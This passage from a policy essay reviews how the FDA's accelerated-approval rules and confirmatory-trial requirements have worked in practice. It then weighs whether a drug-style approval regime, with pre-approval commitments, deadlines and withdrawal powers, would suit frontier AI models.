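According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some drug makers had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trial, or even finished planning it, more than a year after approval. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway" before it approves the drug. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) notes that the FDA "may require" this but doesn't have to. In draft guidance of January 2025, the agency said it generally intended to require it. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* says the FDA may sometimes want every patient enrolled before approval, and may make exceptions for rare diseases, where patients are hard to find.

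The rule makes the company do part of the promised work while it still needs the FDA's approval. Enrolling patients is also easier at that stage, because once a drug is on sale, patients can get it without joining a trial that might assign them to a different treatment.

The law also requires progress reports about every 180 days and gives the FDA a faster way to withdraw an approval. The agency used its new powers in February 2024 to withdraw its approval of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, according to RAPS's *Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty*.

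Early results are encouraging, but they don't yet show that the law works. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that ten of the 11 new products given accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or complete. The law was only days old when that year began, so companies must have planned many of those trials before it passed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* links starting confirmatory trials before approval to faster completion, but companies may start early on the drugs they have most faith in, which would explain part of the difference.

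The FDA's refusals are better evidence that the rule has had an effect. In March 2024 the drug company Regeneron announced that the FDA had declined to approve its lymphoma drug, odronextamab, because enrolment in the confirmatory trials was not far enough along. Regeneron had to make more progress on the trials it had promised before it could sell the drug.

An ongoing trial doesn't make up for weak early evidence. In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for a lung cancer drug, ifinatamab deruxtecan, after the FDA judged their mid-stage data insufficient. Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* that a larger trial had almost finished enrolling. The FDA had little reason to doubt that the companies would finish that trial, but it wanted better evidence before approving the drug.

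Companies are still late with many other studies that the FDA orders after approval. In September 2026, KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* counted hundreds of delayed studies of all kinds. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025, the company had enrolled 21. The study was meant to assess side effects including liver damage, and the FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug may have caused. A health department spokesperson replied that studies can run late for legitimate reasons and that a delay isn't evidence of a safety problem.

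The FDA can also approve drugs without requiring a confirmatory trial. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes an analysis of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025, of which only about a quarter were accelerated. The FDA gave many of the others regular approval on surrogate endpoints from the start, so the makers didn't have to promise the trial that accelerated approval requires.

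### The case for a drug-style regulator for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether the agency's methods suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product only after it has gone through required experiments. Its main attraction is that a product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The developer has to produce the evidence, and the regulator doesn't have to go to court to prevent a release.

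*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider such a system for frontier AI, after some preparatory work. It proposes requiring approval before a large training run and again before deployment. Drug regulation also begins before a product goes on sale. A company must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Requiring approval before training could give officials a chance to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

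An AI regulator could copy the FDA's rule that promised work must begin before approval. When the Commerce Department restored Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Under such a rule, Commerce could have waited to restore it until Anthropic had set up a reporting channel and sent a trial report through it. This would have shown that Anthropic could make the reports, though it wouldn't have guaranteed later ones.

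Deadlines would help too. The inspector general could count late trials because each had a completion date. If a company promises only to report quickly, there is no date to check against. Even with dates, a third of the unfinished applications had overdue trials, so an AI regulator would also need a penalty it was willing to use.

Withdrawal could work better for AI than for drugs if the developer has not released the weights. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. A regulator that can get a model shut down that quickly could accept more uncertainty at release, as long as the harm is likely to develop slowly enough for someone to notice it.

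### Where models differ from medicines

Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly if governments simply copied it. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill approved in 2021 has the same ingredients in 2026, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters within weeks. Requiring a new approval for every change would hold up minor repairs, while requiring none could soon leave customers using a model quite different from the one approved.

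Models are also replaced much sooner than drugs. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks later. Under the FDA's 180-day reporting schedule, the first progress report on GPT-5.6 would have been due in January 2027, after OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. A promised test of a frontier model would have to finish within weeks to affect a decision about that model.

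The lack of an agreed endpoint is harder to fix. Researchers disagree about surrogate endpoints for cancer drugs, but they can eventually count how many patients in each group are still alive. Nobody can run a trial to see how often a frontier model causes a catastrophe, so every approval would rest on surrogates for that risk, such as the number of successful jailbreaks.

A period without harm after release would not be strong evidence that a model is safe either. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. If the year passes without one, her estimate falls only to about 19%. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators may not know which kinds of harm to look for, or how likely they are.

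Most of the harm from a bad drug falls on the patients who take it, and the FDA can accept some failures because a few very good drugs make up for them. A dangerous AI model could injure people who never used it, on a scale that the benefits of other models might never offset. Responsibility is also more spread out, because one company may train the model, another may build it into an agent, and a third may let that agent into its network.

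Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could eventually reduce some of these problems. But even with better tests, a regulator couldn't recall published weights the way a drug maker can collect unsold stock. The regulator would need all its evidence before such a release, because it couldn't withdraw the weights if a promised test failed afterwards.
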